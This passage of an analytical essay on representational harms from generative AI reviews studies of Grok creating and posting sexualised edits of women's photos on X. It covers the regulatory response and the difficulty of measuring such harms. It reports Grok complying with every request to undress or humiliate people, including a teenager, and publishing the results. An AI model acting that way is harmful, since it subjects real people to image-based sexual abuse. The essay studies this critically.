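| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualised images of anyone, whether or not they consented | 65% of 20,000 images |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million images |
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% of 20,000 images |
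| Fontana and colleagues | February 19 to March 27 | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% of 50,041 conversations |

### Why 65% and 3% do not contradict each other

The Center's sample ends on the day X limited image creation to paying users. Fontana and colleagues began collecting data more than a month later, after X had also announced its block on revealing clothes. We would expect a lower figure from the later period even if both groups had used the same definition.

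The two figures measure different things. Suppose a fitness coach posts a photo of herself in a swimsuit and asks Grok to change the background. The Center would count the result because of what she is wearing, but Fontana and colleagues would leave it out because nobody asked Grok to sexualise her. Both would count an image in which Grok undressed an office worker at a stranger's request. The Center's 65% is therefore too broad to measure abuse, while the 3% from Fontana and colleagues covers only the clearest cases in public conversations.

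The choices Fontana and colleagues made in processing their data explain much less of the gap. They had to exclude 1,436 conversations because the pictures were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed them. Even if all of these had been abusive, the share would have stayed below 6%. If they had accepted every conversation the AI model flagged, the share would have been 5.3%.

Fontana and colleagues found confirmed cases of abuse throughout the five weeks, averaging about 41 a day in their sample alone. They have no data from before January and say they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell, so the two figures don't show that the restrictions cut it by 95%.

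The confirmed cases came from 839 users, and nine of them accounted for a fifth of the total. Suspending those nine users might have prevented about 300 cases, unless they opened new accounts. But 669 users appeared only once and together accounted for 44% of the cases, so X could not have solved the problem by removing a few persistent offenders.

Most conversations (85.9%) targeted a single person, and 80.9% of the targets looked feminine. Fontana and colleagues classed 22.7% as private individuals and most of the rest as celebrities, content creators or other public figures. The private share is uncertain because the model that assigned these roles was right only 52% of the time when the researchers checked it. They consider the figure conservative, since the model may have mistaken some private people for content creators. But it may also have made the opposite mistake, so the true share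 could be lower.

### One public reply instead of four steps

Fontana and colleagues describe how, before Grok, someone who wanted to make and spread a fake sexual image of a woman usually had to find a suitable tool, get a photo of her, generate the image in private, and then post it somewhere. Each step took effort, and he could lose interest or change his mind before anyone else saw the image.

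On X, a user could get a sexualised image of a woman made and published by writing one reply. Grok was already part of the site, the photo was often in the post above, and Grok posted the result in the same thread, so the user didn't have to. The woman's own followers might be reading that thread, whereas a visitor to a deepfake forum would have had to go looking for her picture.

The scale was also new, with Grok posting 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted about 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. The totals aren't directly comparable, because a video takes more work than a still image.

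Onlookers could also make requests. Bouchaud collected another 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and found that 97.5% of those written as replies came from someone other than the author of the original post. That figure covers all kinds of requests, including fact-checks, so it reflects general use of Grok rather than the rate of abuse. About a quarter of the 50,000 posts asked for images. Among the users who asked for them, 83% of those whose profile picture showed a face appeared to be men. Only 30% of the profile pictures showed a face, but first names, where users gave them, suggested almost the same share of men.

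In one thread, a teenager shared a picture of herself with a harmless request. Several other users then asked Grok to change the picture. Some requests were sexual, one mocked her with a reference to disability, and one asked for her to be shown in a Nazi uniform. Grok complied every time. The mix of requests suggests that the users wanted to humiliate her as well as to see a sexual picture. Testing Grok on one request at a time would miss how these replies built on each other.

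Because Grok replied in public, a user who would never search for an undressing app could also see it undress somebody in a photo and try the same on the next photo in his feed. This probably helped the trend to spread, but the counts of images don't show how much of the spread was due to imitation rather than to Musk's publicity or the new feature itself.

### Sexual abuse and representational harm

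These images wrong the woman in the picture even if they change nobody's view of women. Researchers call making or sharing sexual images of someone without their consent "image-based sexual abuse". Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people in which victims described isolation and a rupture in their social lives. The interviews took place years before Grok's editing feature, but there is little reason to think a public image on X would hurt less.

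The images are a representational harm in Katzman and colleagues' sense if they help to keep women as a group in a subordinate position. They plausibly do, because they present a woman as a body for strangers to use, whatever she was posting about. If she is a politician discussing a budget, a sexualised reply shifts attention from her argument to her appearance. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, described the images as "demeaning sexual deepfakes".

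Either of the two harms can occur without the other. If users had made as many images of men as of women, each victim would have suffered the same abuse, but the images would have been less demeaning to women as a group. Images of fictional women would not have subjected anyone to image-based abuse, but in large numbers they could still demean women. The Grok images did both kinds of harm because most of them showed women and many showed real women.

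The picture of Musk in a bikini illustrates why the target's gender matters. Musk chose to share it, and it was funny because people don't expect to judge a rich businessman by how he looks in swimwear. Women have long been judged that way, so the same edit to a woman's photo repeats a familiar insult, much as the "gorillas" label did for Black users. Men who did not agree to be undressed were victims too, and 19.1% of the targets in Fontana and colleagues' data looked masculine. One user asked Grok to put Donald Trump in a bunny costume, and even that joke arguably depends on the idea that looking like a sexualised woman degrades a man.

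Sexualised images can lower women's standing even if the users who made them acted out of curiosity or lust and had no wish to demean women, because a group's standing depends on what people see and how they respond to it. Motives vary. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites research that lists money, curiosity, power and revenge, as well as a desire to demean and silence victims.

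A more serious objection is that viewers knew the images were fake and may have thought no less of women afterwards. No experiment has tested this with these images. The experiments on pictures of jobs suggest that AI-generated pictures can affect people who know they are AI-generated, but those experiments were about who does what work, not sexualised images. It is also unknown how many women stopped posting photos or left X. So while there is direct evidence of experiential harm to individuals, the pragmatic harm to women as a group remains an inference from who was targeted, how they were targeted, and who could see the images.

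Balanced training data would have done almost nothing to prevent either harm. With as many pictures of men as of women, Grok might have edited both equally well, but users would still have chosen mostly pictures of women. A developer could instead make a model worse at producing sexual images of anyone, and researchers have proposed ways to do so. The company would have to decide whether to limit its product in this way, however balanced the training data was.

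### What the company chose

When X limited the tool to paying users, the number of images fell within days, though attitudes to women can hardly have changed in that time. This shows that X could quickly reduce the volume by changing who had access. The drop covers images of every kind, so it doesn't show that the share of sexualised ones fell. While misogyny helps explain why users picked women, company policy also helps explain why so many users could make such images so easily.

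Musk defended Grok by saying that it refuses to produce anything illegal, and that when "adversarial hacking" makes it do something unexpected, the company fixes the bug. This defence fits poorly with Bouchaud's finding that users made their requests openly and Grok carried them out. Legality is also a low standard, since an image can be lawful in some countries and still demean the woman in it.

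Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that the company has also blamed users for what they asked Grok to do. According to Masnick, Musk warned that people who made illegal images would "suffer consequences", police arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, and xAI sued one user while facing lawsuits itself. Holding users responsible is reasonable, but it doesn't excuse the company, which gave them the tool, the photos and the audience.

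In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, arguing that the weak safeguards were deliberate (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). Virginia alleges that the company saw a chance to increase its profits by letting people make nonconsensual explicit images. Musk had at first laughed at the images and praised the growth in users, but the company responded to the lawsuits with a long statement about protecting children. No court has ruled on the states' claims.

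Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, according to reports cited by Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. A larger team might not have stopped the launch, but two or three people could hardly have tested a feature on this scale, let alone handled the complaints.

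The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has published mentions Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of sexual images of children as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or a system related to it, although a company might argue that a chatbot is a separate product from a social network. Vergnolle's argument is hard to dispute for Grok's public account, because its replies are posts on X.

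X also made outside scrutiny harder by refusing to give data to AlgorithmWatch, which wanted to study how undressing apps spread, and to Fontana and colleagues, who wanted to study Grok. Fontana and colleagues then collected public replies through their own accounts, which probably broke X's rules. The European Commission had already fined X €120 million at the end of 2025, before the scandal, for offences that included withholding public data from researchers.

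Some of X's policies were lax long before Grok could edit photos. Marsh reported an account on X that promoted undressing tools by asking readers if they had ever wanted to see a neighbour naked, and X replied that the post broke no rules. In a 2024 experiment that Fontana and colleagues describe, researchers reported some intimate images to X as non-consensual nudity and others as breaches of copyright. X promptly removed the images reported for copyright, but within three weeks it had removed none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

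### Investigations and new laws

Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, 2026, under Britain's Online Safety Act. It found that some users who had not proved their age could see pornography on X, and X changed its systems in response. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to whether X had protected people in Britain from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on October 14, lists the case as open, with no provisional finding against X and another update due by the end of the year. If Ofcom finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site.

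The European Commission also began a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act in early 2026. It had not reached a decision by December 3, when Vergnolle wrote that the US government was putting intense pressure on European regulators to enforce the Act less strictly. In Canada, the privacy commissioner provisionally found that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in proper safeguards from the start, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026).

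Journalists kept finding sexualised images. IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) in June. In October, The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited Reuters findings that Grok had still made sexualised images of people even when users said those people had not consented.

On December 2, 2026, the EU began banning AI systems that generate sexually explicit or intimate images of people without their consent, or sexual images of children. Companies may not sell such systems in the EU, and nobody may use them there. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, called the images "a form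 of gender-based violence, mainly targeting women and girls".

Laws against undressing apps may fail to cover Grok, which people also use for many other things. The British MP Chi Onwurah raised this problem about a planned UK ban, which seemed to cover only apps whose sole function is to make nude images, according to *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes*. The EU's broader rules can cover a general-purpose chatbot because they also bar AI systems that lack adequate technical safeguards against making such material, as Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

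The EU ban may still miss many of the images that Grok made. It covers realistic pictures of an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or of the person in sexually explicit activities. A picture of a woman in a bikini might fit neither description, even if a stranger generated it to humiliate her. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 42% of the confirmed cases involved a request to remove clothing or increase nudity, and 60% involved a request to make clothes more revealing or show more skin (a case could involve both). The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until January 8, 2027, so the ban's scope may become clearer.

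### Whether such laws reduce the activity

The best evidence so far comes from the United States, and it is discouraging. On April 28, 2025, the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The site MrDeepfakes closed within a week, after a company it relied on withdrew its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro studied what happened next on three other sites, 4chan and two they chose not to name.

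Interest in pornography changes over time for many reasons, so Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used the number of posts in other pornographic categories on the same sites to predict how many deepfake posts there would have been without the two events. The actual numbers matched or exceeded the predictions on all three sites, and requests for new fakes also grew. They conclude that the activity moved elsewhere instead of shrinking.

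It may have moved, but better AI tools could also explain the growth. Image generators improved during 2025, which would have increased the number of deepfakes without affecting other pornography, and the prediction could not account for that. On one site, the increase began before the House vote. The law might even have slowed the growth. The data end in September 2025, four months after the law was enacted, and the researchers saw no sign that the sites were removing images. Their study therefore tests the effect of passing a law and losing one large website, and provides little evidence about what sustained enforcement would do.

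Regulating X may work better than regulating forums. People who visit a deepfake forum have sought it out and can look for another. Many of those who used Grok may have done so only because it was readily available on X, and the sharp fall after January 8 is consistent with this. Ofcom (2026) told platforms in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images. It is too early to know whether the measures will have a similar effect.

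The EU ban had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026) found in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still available in Germany and Italy that morning. Such sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on users ticking a box to say they had consent. In a test of ten sites using a realistic picture of a fictitious woman or man, none rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free.

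The test used an invented person to avoid abusing a real one, so it can't prove that the sites would break the law, which protects only identifiable people. A site's operators could claim that the site would have recognised and refused a photo of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process pictures or a legal way to test them with photos that real people have donated for the purpose.

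## Why these harms are hard to define and measure inside the model

To find representational harms before releasing a model, developers usually give it many inputs and examine the outputs. These tests catch slurs and many stereotypes, but some harms depend on facts that don't appear in the output.

### One output in two settings

A model sets the probability of each output *y* given an input *x*, written *p*(*y* | *x*). The harm that the output does also depends on the audience *a* and the social conditions *c*:

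harm = *H*(*y*, *a*, *c*)

Suppose someone asks an image generator for "nurses on a hospital ward" and gets four pictures, all of women. A museum uses them in an exhibition about a hospital in 1950, when most nurses were women, and visitors learn something true about the past. A school prints the same four pictures in a careers leaflet for 14-year-olds, and boys who read it may conclude that nursing is not for them.

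Let *H* be 0 in the museum and 1 in the leaflet. Any test that uses only outputs gives the same result in both settings, because *p*(*y* | *x*) is the same in both. The test must therefore either miss the harm in the leaflet or flag harmless pictures in the museum. Testing more pictures wouldn't help, and neither would a complete understanding of the model's internal workings, since these determine *p* and the two settings differ only in *a* and *c*.

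The argument is narrower than it may look. It applies only where *H* really does vary, and a sentence that calls some group subhuman will demean that group in front of almost any audience. A developer who can't identify the setting can also aim for the lowest harm on average:

average harm = Σ *P*(*a*, *c*) × *H*(*y*, *a*, *c*)

Here *P* is the share of requests that come from each setting, and Σ means adding up the results for all the settings. Suppose 90% of requests for pictures of nurses come from schools and 10% from museums. Pictures of women alone would have an average harm of 0.9. Pictures of women and men would be harmless in the schools' leaflets but credit men with women's work in the museums, for an average of 0.1. Mixed pictures are the better default, but they are wrong for every museum. The developer also needs to know *P* and *H*, and cannot find either by examining the model.

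*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about fairness. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything around it. The paper calls it a category error to look for fairness inside the box, because fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, and the software is only one part of them. A list of dismissals, for example, would not show which were illegal, since an employer who fires a woman because of her race breaks the law but may lawfully fire her for another reason.

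The paper describes five "traps" that follow from leaving society out. In the framing trap, developers test one part of a system and draw conclusions about the whole. In an invented example, software recommends releasing 60% of Black defendants and 60% of white defendants before trial. The judge accepts every recommendation to detain, but rejects a third of the recommendations to release Black defendants and a tenth of those to release white defendants. The court then releases 40% of Black defendants and 54% of white defendants, so the developer's guarantee of equal treatment holds only for the software's recommendations.

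### Context missing from the input

The museum could have asked for "nurses in 1950". Putting the setting in the prompt is often the easiest solution, but it works only if the software uses that information.

In February 2024, people who asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received some that showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also produced racially diverse popes and American founding fathers. Google soon suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president, explained that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players, for example, would not always produce the same kind of person. The tuning did not account for requests where a range was plainly wrong.

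The rule was a reasonable response to the stereotyped job pictures that earlier image generators produced. But it hid the racism when applied to pictures of an army that served a racist state. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap, in which a solution designed for one social setting misleads people or does harm in another. They compare it to French light bulbs and electric generators that failed in West Africa, whose engineers had not considered how villages would share a generator or pay for electricity.

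Gemini's mistake is good evidence against fixed rules, but weaker evidence that software in general can't handle context, because the year was in the prompt and a better system could have used it. Cases are harder when nobody supplies the context. A teacher may not mention that the pictures are for a leaflet, a user may lie about the purpose, and someone may repost a picture years later for an audience its maker didn't anticipate. Asking every user for more detail would also create the extra work and loss of privacy that Cha objects to in personalised chatbots.

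### People who disagree about the harm

A developer who knew everything about the setting would still need a value for *H*, and people give different values. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American adults which of an AI model's biases most deserved a review.

The researchers first had GPT-5.4 play 20 invented people from each group, with groups defined by race, gender identity or political views. Each character chose between two actions in an everyday situation, such as taking a printed name tag or making one. The researchers kept 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. They had searched for such differences and had often rewritten situations that showed none, so the total doesn't measure how common the biases are. Participants then saw pairs drawn from 306 of these situations and made 8,010 choices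 between them.

On pairs that several people judged, participants picked the same case only 52.9% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Some of this disagreement probably arose because many pairs contained two cases of similar importance, on which even people with identical values would split. Taken together, the choices still placed 70 cases clearly above or below the average, compared with about 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random.

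The participants' written explanations are better evidence of real disagreement. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this made women seem scared of anyone who rang the bell, while another thought it was just what a woman would do. Participants gave opposing interpretations like these for 31 cases.

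Some participants excused a disparity because it matched a stereotype. In 28 explanations they dismissed a case as realistic, and in 13 they defended the result by citing a stereotype. One wrote that men are "normally more handsoff" with children. In nine explanations, participants rejected results because they contradicted a stereotype. When male characters called caregivers more often than female ones did, one participant said the numbers seemed off because women are more attentive to children.

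These small numbers come from 451 explanations by 88 people, who were not a representative sample of the public. They still show a serious problem with measuring harm by popular vote. The more widely people believe a stereotype, the more realistic it looks and the less harm they report, so the measure may be least sensitive to the most entrenched stereotypes. For example, all 20 non-binary characters made their own name tags, which portrays a varied group as uniformly private, and participants ranked that case 276th of 306.

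Participants gave more weight to high stakes, and to groups whose members all behaved identically, than to the size of the gap between groups. Gap size was barely correlated with their choices in cases about race or gender identity (0.04 and 0.06) and somewhat more correlated in cases about political views (0.26). Auditors often start with the largest gap, so they would have chosen different priorities.

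Combining people's judgements of harm is also difficult. Suppose that 10 people in 100 rate one output 8 out of 10 for harm and the other 90 rate it 0, while all 100 rate a second output 1. The averages are 0.8 and 1, so the second output ranks as more harmful on average. Someone who cares most about the people worst affected would reverse the order, and no one can tell from the ratings alone which method is right.

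### Effects too slow to measure

A system's effect on any one person may be too small to worry about, but its combined effect on a group could be large. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives the example of a system that makes each person very slightly less likely to apply for a certain job, which could add up to a large drop in applications from the whole group.

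Such effects are hard to detect. In an experiment that compares two groups, researchers who want an 80% chance of finding a real effect need roughly

people in each group = 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the size of the effect in standard deviations. With about 100 people per group, as in the study of mislabelled ovens, an experiment can reliably detect an effect of 0.4. An effect of 0.05 would require 6,400 people in each group, and an effect of 0.01 would require 160,000.

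A long study would allow small effects to build up, but participants drop out, and companies replace their models every few months. A comparison group is also increasingly hard to find, because people who avoid AI differ from those who use it and still see the pictures and text that other people generate.

Researchers have mostly measured individual components of AI systems, which is easier than measuring the harm users experience. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. Of the 791 measures, 104 concerned representational harm. Those 104 covered training data, models or outputs, and none covered how people interact with the output or how the whole system behaves. Across all 791, the review found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one component to a harm that users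 experienced.

The review stopped collecting papers in February 2024 and covered only computing research. Several of the experiments on job pictures did measure effects on people, though mostly within minutes. The gap therefore seems real but avoidable.

Relying on whatever is easy to count can also change what people care about, a form of what Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. Criminal sentences serve at least seven purposes, including deterrence and rehabilitation. A risk score is mainly relevant to one of them, keeping dangerous people locked up, and courts that use the score may start to favour that purpose. Similarly, a company that sets a target for the percentage of women in its pictures of construction workers could meet it with sexualised caricatures like those Kay and colleagues found.

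### Predictions that change what they predict

*H* is harder to measure because a widely used model can change *c*. If a bank predicts that a customer will struggle to repay a loan, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes.

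Ordinary machine learning assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. In the theory of performative prediction, they come from *D*(*θ*), the data that the world produces while people use a model with settings *θ*. A model is "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so that retraining on those data would leave it unchanged. It is "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data that result from its own use.

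The paper illustrates the difference with a biased coin, but the same mathematics can describe a careers website. Suppose that the site publishes the probability that a person will apply for an engineering course, and that the forecast affects who applies. Let *X* be 1 for men and −1 for women:

forecast = 0.5 + *θX*

actual probability = 0.5 + *μX* + *εθX*

Here *μ* is the difference that would exist anyway, and *ε* is how strongly people respond to the forecast. If *μ* is 0.1 and there are no forecasts, 60% of men and 40% of women apply. Now let *ε* be 0.3. The stable model is

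*θ* = *μ* / (1 − *ε*) = 0.1 / 0.7 ≈ 0.143

The site forecasts that 64.3% of men and 35.7% of women will apply, and exactly those percentages do. An auditor who compared the forecasts with the applications would find no error, even though the gap between men and women has grown from 20 percentage points to nearly 29. The hiring loop described earlier works in much the same way.

The optimal model is more troubling:

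*θ* = *μ* / (1 − 2*ε*) = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25

This model forecasts 75% for men and 25% for women, but the actual figures are 67.5% and 32.5%. Although these forecasts exaggerate the gap, their average squared error is lower than the stable model's (0.225 compared with 0.230) because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. A developer who minimised error alone would therefore widen the gap further. To avoid this, the developer would have to penalise the gap as well as the error.

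Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. They also assume that the same model always produces the same data whenever it is deployed. That assumption rules out much of what matters here, such as a group's growing impatience with a stereotype after years of hearing it.

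Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the theory to stronger feedback, including feedback that varies over time. In the simplest version, the outcome is a fixed part *s*, which the model doesn't affect, plus *β* times the prediction. The developer can add a penalty *δ* that discourages large predictions. As long as *β* isn't too large for the penalty, retraining settles at

prediction = *s* / (1 + *δ* − *β*)

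In the hiring example, *s* was the employers' own bias of 5 points and *β* was 0.6. Without a penalty, the prediction settles at 12.5 points, as before. With a penalty of 1.2, it settles at about 3.1 points. Because the model now understates the gap, the actual gap falls to about 6.9 points (5 + 0.6 × 3.1).

Hardt also shows how to use three successive versions of a model to estimate the strength of the feedback, *β*. If the predicted gap is 0 in the first version, 5 in the second and 8 in the third, the changes are 5 and 3, and *β* is 3/5, or 0.6. An auditor could use this method to measure a model's influence without surveying anybody, but it fails if *s* or *β* changes between versions.

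Hardt calls the fixed part a "stable signal" and gives the quality of a video as an example. In hiring, the stable signal may be prejudice, so a model that settles on it would be stable but unfair. The theory also applies to generative models that learn from their own output. A 2023 survey, also called *Performative Prediction*, describes a proof that these models stabilize under retraining if generated data are a small enough share of their training data.

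### Does the harm lie in the output or in people's minds?

Researchers also disagree about what to measure. Chien and Danks reviewed existing definitions of representational harm and found that most describe behaviour, such as demeaning language or discrimination. They consider such behaviour evidence of the harm and define the harm itself as a change in people's thoughts or feelings that may leave them worse off.

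Chien and Danks give the example of a loan applicant whom an algorithm rates as a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. The applicant has lost no resource, but if the rating is wrong and leads them to think less of themselves, they have still suffered a representational harm. Chien and Danks point out that psychologists already have questionnaires for many such changes, including the Social Phobia Inventory and the Decision Regret Scale. But they warn that surveying users after every interaction would annoy people and bias the answers, so companies would often have to infer the changes from behaviour.

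Corvi and colleagues use speech act theory, J. L. Austin's account of how people do things by speaking, to define representational harm by its effect on society. The words "Can you pass the salt?" have the purpose of a request and may have many effects: someone may pass the salt, or pour it on the floor. In their account, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are purposes that readers recognise in a system's words, and the representational harm is an effect, the "entrenchment" of a harmful social hierarchy. They hold that entrenchment happens at the moment of output, while changes in beliefs and feelings may come then or later.

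If a company tested a chatbot and deleted its replies unread, a reply saying that gay men are not very masculine would do no harm for Chien and Danks, because it would not change anybody's thoughts or feelings. For Corvi and colleagues, it would entrench the hierarchy further as soon as the software produced it. That is hard to accept, particularly since they also say that the meaning of a system's output depends on how a human interprets it. They probably have in mind a conversation in which someone reads the reply as it appears, but their definition would be stronger if it required a reader.

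Suppose a man who is certain that women make bad engineers asks a chatbot whether he is right, and it agrees. His beliefs stay the same and he feels fine, so under a definition based on change there seems to be no harm. Corvi and colleagues can say that the reply helped keep the hierarchy in place. Chien and Danks could answer that his belief might have weakened if the chatbot had disagreed, and that we should compare what he believes now with what he would otherwise have believed. This is a good answer, but it makes the harm much harder to measure, because no questionnaire can record beliefs that a person would have had.

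The loan example suggests that a definition based on thoughts and feelings may also cover too much, because accurate bad news can lower a person's opinion of themselves. Chien and Danks accept that a negative depiction is sometimes justified, for example if it helps a government see who lacks access to credit, so they need a further standard to separate harmful changes of mind from justified ones. Corvi and colleagues have one, since they count only effects that strengthen an unjust ranking of groups.

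But that standard again depends on *c*, so applying either definition requires more than the output. A sentence alone can't show whether a hierarchy exists in a society or whether it is harmful. The purpose of the words can also depend on the setting. A chatbot might quote a racist slogan to explain it to a history class, but the same words without the explanation would demean people.

We think the two accounts work best together. Rismani and colleagues borrow safety engineering's distinction between a hazard, which is a condition that could lead to harm, and the harm itself. A wet floor is a hazard even if nobody slips. The kinds of output Corvi and colleagues describe are hazards, and a developer can look for them before release. Finding out whether anyone was harmed requires studying people, as Chien and Danks recommend.

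### What formal methods can still do

Mathematics can still help. If a developer records the setting as part of the input, the model becomes *p*(*y* | *x*, *a*, *c*). It can then produce different pictures for the museum and the school, and the developer can test each setting separately. These tests cover only the settings that somebody thought to include, but they would have been enough to catch the problem with Gemini's pictures of soldiers.

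Formal methods can also give errors different costs, as Wang and colleagues suggest for photo labels, and the costs can vary with the setting. Selbst and colleagues point out that when software screens job applications, wrongly rejecting someone ends that person's chances, while wrongly accepting someone costs the employer an extra interview. In criminal justice, a false alarm can keep a person in jail. The total cost is

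cost = Σ (number of errors × cost of each error)

added up over each group and type of error. Take the photo labeller that made 30 "oven" errors on women and 30 on men. If an error on a woman counts double, the cost is 90 (30 × 2 + 30 × 1). Changing the labeller so that it makes 20 errors on women and 40 on men lowers the cost to 80, although a parity check would now fail it. The calculation is simple, and it forces the developer to state a value judgement that a parity check hides.

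For text, Corvi and colleagues offer a checklist that divides stereotyping, demeaning and erasing into about three dozen patterns, such as saying what a group should be like, comparing its members to children, or denying that it exists. Two people who disagree about whether a reply is "offensive" may still agree that it compares a group to children. The checklist also separates mentioning a group from demeaning it. Asking where the local gay community likes to meet mentions sexual orientation without demeaning anyone, so a filter that blocked every mention of gay people would wrongly block that question.

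The checklist applies to one output at a time, and Corvi and colleagues designed it for language. It would miss a page of 100 CEO pictures with only 11 women, because nothing is wrong with any single picture. It would also miss the vague descriptions of biryani, which demean nobody. Developers would need to combine it with counts across many outputs.

Practitioners who measure representational harms report that the available tools often don't suit their needs. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) describes interviews with 12 practitioners at technology companies, startups and other organisations. Eleven doubted that public tests measured what they were supposed to, and 11 said the tests were not specific enough to their product or its users. For example, a dataset of general conversations may be of little use for testing a customer service chatbot.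 Nine said measuring representational harms required more and different information than measuring harms such as privacy violations, and six of the 12 specifically mentioned context.

Some obstacles had more to do with companies than with the concept. Two practitioners felt less commercial pressure to measure representational harm than other harms. Some said their colleagues considered testing for openly demeaning text a waste of time because modern models were so unlikely to produce it. Others found that nobody valued a measurement unless it came with a way to fix the problem. Twelve people are too few to represent the industry, and the interviews date from mid-2024, but the last complaint suggests that better measures alone would not be enough.

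### Accuracy and equal standing

Many developers avoid choosing values for *H* by aiming for accuracy, for example by matching the share of women among pictured doctors to the real share. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (Engelmann and Susser, 2026) argues that this is the wrong goal. Accurate pictures can help maintain an injustice. For example, image searches for doctors returned mostly men and searches for nurses mostly women, roughly in line with US employment at the time. It is also unclear who has the authority to say what depicts a group accurately. Groups change and overlap, and their members disagree about what defines them, so there may be no fixed reality for a picture to match.

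They propose judging depictions by what the political philosopher Nancy Fraser calls parity of participation, which requires that all adults can deal with one another as peers. Money alone doesn't guarantee this. In one of Fraser's examples, a Black Wall Street banker can't get a taxi to stop. On this view, even an accurate depiction is unjust if it helps lower a group's standing as peers.

The standard also limits which complaints count. White supremacists might say that living alongside other races as equals damages their self-esteem, but satisfying them would require lowering the standing of others. The same reasoning gives designers a better way to respond to the men who disliked seeing "lipstick" on their pictures than guessing at their motives. Designers could ask whether the label, or the effort to avoid it, makes it harder for anyone to take part in society as an equal.

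Parity of participation is a clearer standard for judging Gemini's images than accuracy or diversity. Showing women and people of colour as scientists may help them to be accepted as scientists, even if the images overstate their current numbers. Showing them as Nazi soldiers does not help anyone participate, and it obscures how the Nazi state treated people it considered inferior.

The answer is much less obvious for ordinary requests. Engelmann and Susser see a case for showing more women as doctors than the statistics justify, but they acknowledge arguments against it, including the loss of reliability and trust. They agree with Fraser that no metric or algorithm can calculate parity of participation, and that people have to settle such questions through public debate.

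This conclusion may be too strong. Some of what matters for equal standing can be measured, such as whether girls who see more female engineers go on to apply for engineering courses. Such measurements can't settle what justice requires, but they can show that a proposed remedy doesn't work. A harder problem is that public debate is slow and often never ends, while an image generator has to draw something as soon as a user types "doctor". Selbst and colleagues object to fixing a contested idea of fairness in code without an open process. A company can't avoid having some rule, but it can publish the rule, whereas Google's users had to work out Gemini's from the pictures. It can also change the rule when people show that it does harm.
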